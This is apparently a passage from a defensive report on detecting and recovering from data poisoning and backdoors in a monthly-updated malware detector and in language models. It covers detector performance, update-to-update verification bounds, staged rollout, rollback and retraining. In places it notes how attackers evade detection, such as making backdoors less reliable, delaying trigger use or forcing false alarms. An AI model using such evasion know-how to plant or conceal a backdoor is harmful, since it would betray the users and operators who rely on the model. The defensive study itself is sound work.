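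The research teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the numbers that make up a model, without running it on any input. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the defender has other clean and poisoned models to compare. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, especially as the models grew.

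Both methods can raise false alarms, because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such faults natural trojans. An attacker can sometimes exploit them too, so an alarm may be worth acting on even if nobody tampered with the data.

Detectors that did well in one test often did worse in others. Many still worked when a model's design changed but were very sensitive to its training settings, such as the learning rate. The company could train poisoned copies of its own malware detector for comparison, but it might have to train new ones whenever it changed those settings. Combining detectors from different research teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

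Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to find. In a test on language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly when the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An earlier test on question-answering models found a much smaller difference, so the evidence is mixed. This matters for models that are updated often because later clean training can leave a backdoor that works only occasionally.

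Another experiment used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For each backdoor in 40 language models, researchers trained probes to recognise when it was active. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.993, which is almost perfect. But they trained the probes on inputs containing the trigger, which a company won't have until it has caught an attack. A probe could then warn of further attempts.

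Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the largest language models, which can have far too many possible triggers to search, including abstract ideas and the course of a conversation. Their experiments did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. Scanning each candidate is a sensible extra check for a small malware detector, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a large language model is clean.

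### Comparing one update with the next

The company can also look for signs of poisoning by measuring how far each update moves the model's weights. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) developed such a check for models that learn from one batch at a time and are penalized for moving too far from their old weights.

A large change in the weights doesn't by itself show which update was poisoned. Suppose a model is a single number whose correct value is 10. A poisoned update moves it from 10 to 14, and then an honest update moves it to 11. The honest update also makes a large change, because it is correcting the earlier damage.

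Hu and Duan's method, task-to-task verification, compares the two latest updates after removing the influence of everything that came before them. The resulting score stays steady when both batches are clean and usually jumps when either is poisoned. If the score rises far above its recent average, the method discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which one was bad.

They tested this on two collections of photographs, each divided into 100 batches, with 10 of them chosen at random and poisoned. The method detected every attack. On one collection, accuracy remained fairly stable during the attacks, so someone who watched only accuracy could have missed them. After the method discarded the suspect updates, the model did about as well as an unattacked model.

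For a linear model, Hu and Duan also proved a limit on the remaining error. If *K* of *T* updates are poisoned, and ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm at any point in the run, then the error is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

The main result assumes that *K* stays fixed while *T* grows. Hu and Duan add that *K* may also grow if the ordinary noise in the data has few extreme values and *K* grows more slowly than *T*. In either case, the share of updates that are poisoned must keep shrinking.

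This condition is hard to meet for a company that updates once a month. By the formula, doubling the number of poisoned updates from three to six makes the bound four times as large. If the three occurred in 36 updates, the company would need a total of 144 updates, or 12 years, to bring the bound back to its earlier level with six.

If an attacker poisons a fixed share of all updates and always pushes the model in the same direction, no method of this type can guarantee that the error will disappear. Hu and Duan prove this with a model that is again a single number. Let *w*\* be the correct value and Δ the amount by which the attacker shifts every batch. At update *t*, the model keeps a fraction *c_t* of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. After *T* updates, its average error is

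$$\Delta + c_1c_2\cdots c_T\,(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

where *w*₀ is the starting value. If the model learns enough from new data, the product of the *c* terms shrinks to zero and the error settles at Δ. If the product doesn't shrink to zero, the model never fully corrects its starting error. The defender can't avoid both problems.

A malware author who uploads files every month is closer to this case than to an occasional attack, so more updates will not remove the error. The detector won't necessarily fail, because Δ may be small if the author supplies only a tiny part of each batch.

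The positive result also assumes that the right answers never change, which rules out concept drift, and that the attacker alters only labels. Both assumptions suit malware poorly. The result concerns general error, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary performance. A sudden real change in the data can also raise the score, and each false alarm makes the company lose two updates. An attacker could exploit this by poisoning every other batch so crudely that the company discards every update.

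The full check stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* weights. A linear detector with 2,351 features needs about 17 million, which is easily manageable, but a large language model would need far too many. An approximation reduces the storage to a small multiple of *p*.

### Releasing in stages

A candidate that passes these checks can run alongside the current detector before replacing it. The company records where the two disagree, but customers still get the old detector's verdicts. This covers many more programs than a holdout set. If customers scan 10 million files a day, a change affecting 0.1% of scans shows up 10,000 times a day, compared with twice in a holdout set of 2,000 files. The company doesn't need labels to find the disagreements, but analysts still have to work out which model is right.

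Programs that the old detector classifies as malicious and the candidate classifies as harmless deserve the most attention, because a working backdoor would produce this disagreement on malware the old detector could already detect. But an attacker can avoid this check by waiting until the full release to use the trigger.

The company can then give the new detector to 1% of customers, and to the rest a few days later if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from an obvious fault, such as blocking a popular program. Meanwhile, the other customers still have an older detector, and an attacker among the first 1% gets a few days to study the new one. Choosing the first customers at random each time makes it harder for an attacker to get early access.

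### Rollback, tracing and retraining

If a problem appears after release, the quickest response is a rollback to an earlier model. The company can do this in minutes if it has kept the old weights and settings, but the restored model is stale. In the earlier cost example, the error rate rose by two percentage points for each month of a model's age. Suppose the company learns in September that its March update poisoned its detector. The last clean model, from February, is now seven months old and makes 1,400 more errors a month on 10,000 predictions than a fresh model would.

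If the company knows the trigger, it may do better to keep the current model for a while and block any program that contains the trigger. Reese and colleagues call this sample rejection. It works only for triggers the company has found, and the same attacker may have planted others. It would also block some harmless programs if the trigger is made of common feature values.

The company then has to find out when the poisoning began. If it has caught one malicious program with the trigger, it can run that program through every archived release, with and without the trigger. The first release in which the trigger changes the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless" shows which update to investigate. This test takes almost no computing because the models already exist. It can still date the poisoning too late if earlier planted files were too few to change the verdict.

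If the company uses temporal aggregation, it can also use the votes to calculate, for any suspicious verdict, how long ago an attack must have started to have changed it. This is possible because Wang and Feizi's condition works even when some of the data are already poisoned.

Analysts can then use the records of origin to find the planted files. They look for the trigger in files that arrived before the suspect update, then check everything else from the same accounts. If they can't identify the planted files individually, the company can delete everything from those accounts, or the whole month's data. With a 12-month training window, deleting one month removes about a twelfth of the data, which is usually an acceptable loss. The company also has to discard any pseudo-labels produced by a poisoned model.

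Deleting files does not change a model that has already trained on them. If the company trains its detector from scratch, it needs one new training run without the deleted files. If it fine-tunes the detector, it has to return to the February weights and repeat every later update with the cleaned data. For a language model, this can take much less computing than training from scratch. In Li and colleagues' simulation of monthly updates, repeating the seven updates from March to September would take less than a tenth as many tokens. The developer must have saved both the February weights and the data for each update.

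Retraining without the planted files is more reliable than trying to remove the backdoor from the current weights, provided the company has found all the files. Removal would be quicker, but Reese and colleagues found no method that could guarantee complete removal without harming the model's normal performance. After retraining, the company should test the new model on the program that revealed the attack and on variants of it.

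Fast recovery would also make temporal aggregation more useful. Wang and Feizi point out that if a defender can reverse an attack soon after it succeeds, forcing each attack to take longer may leave attackers with little to gain. An attacker might spend 13 months winning a majority of the votes and lose it within days. Recovering that fast depends on someone noticing the attack quickly, and a malware author who uses a backdoor sparingly may keep it for much longer.
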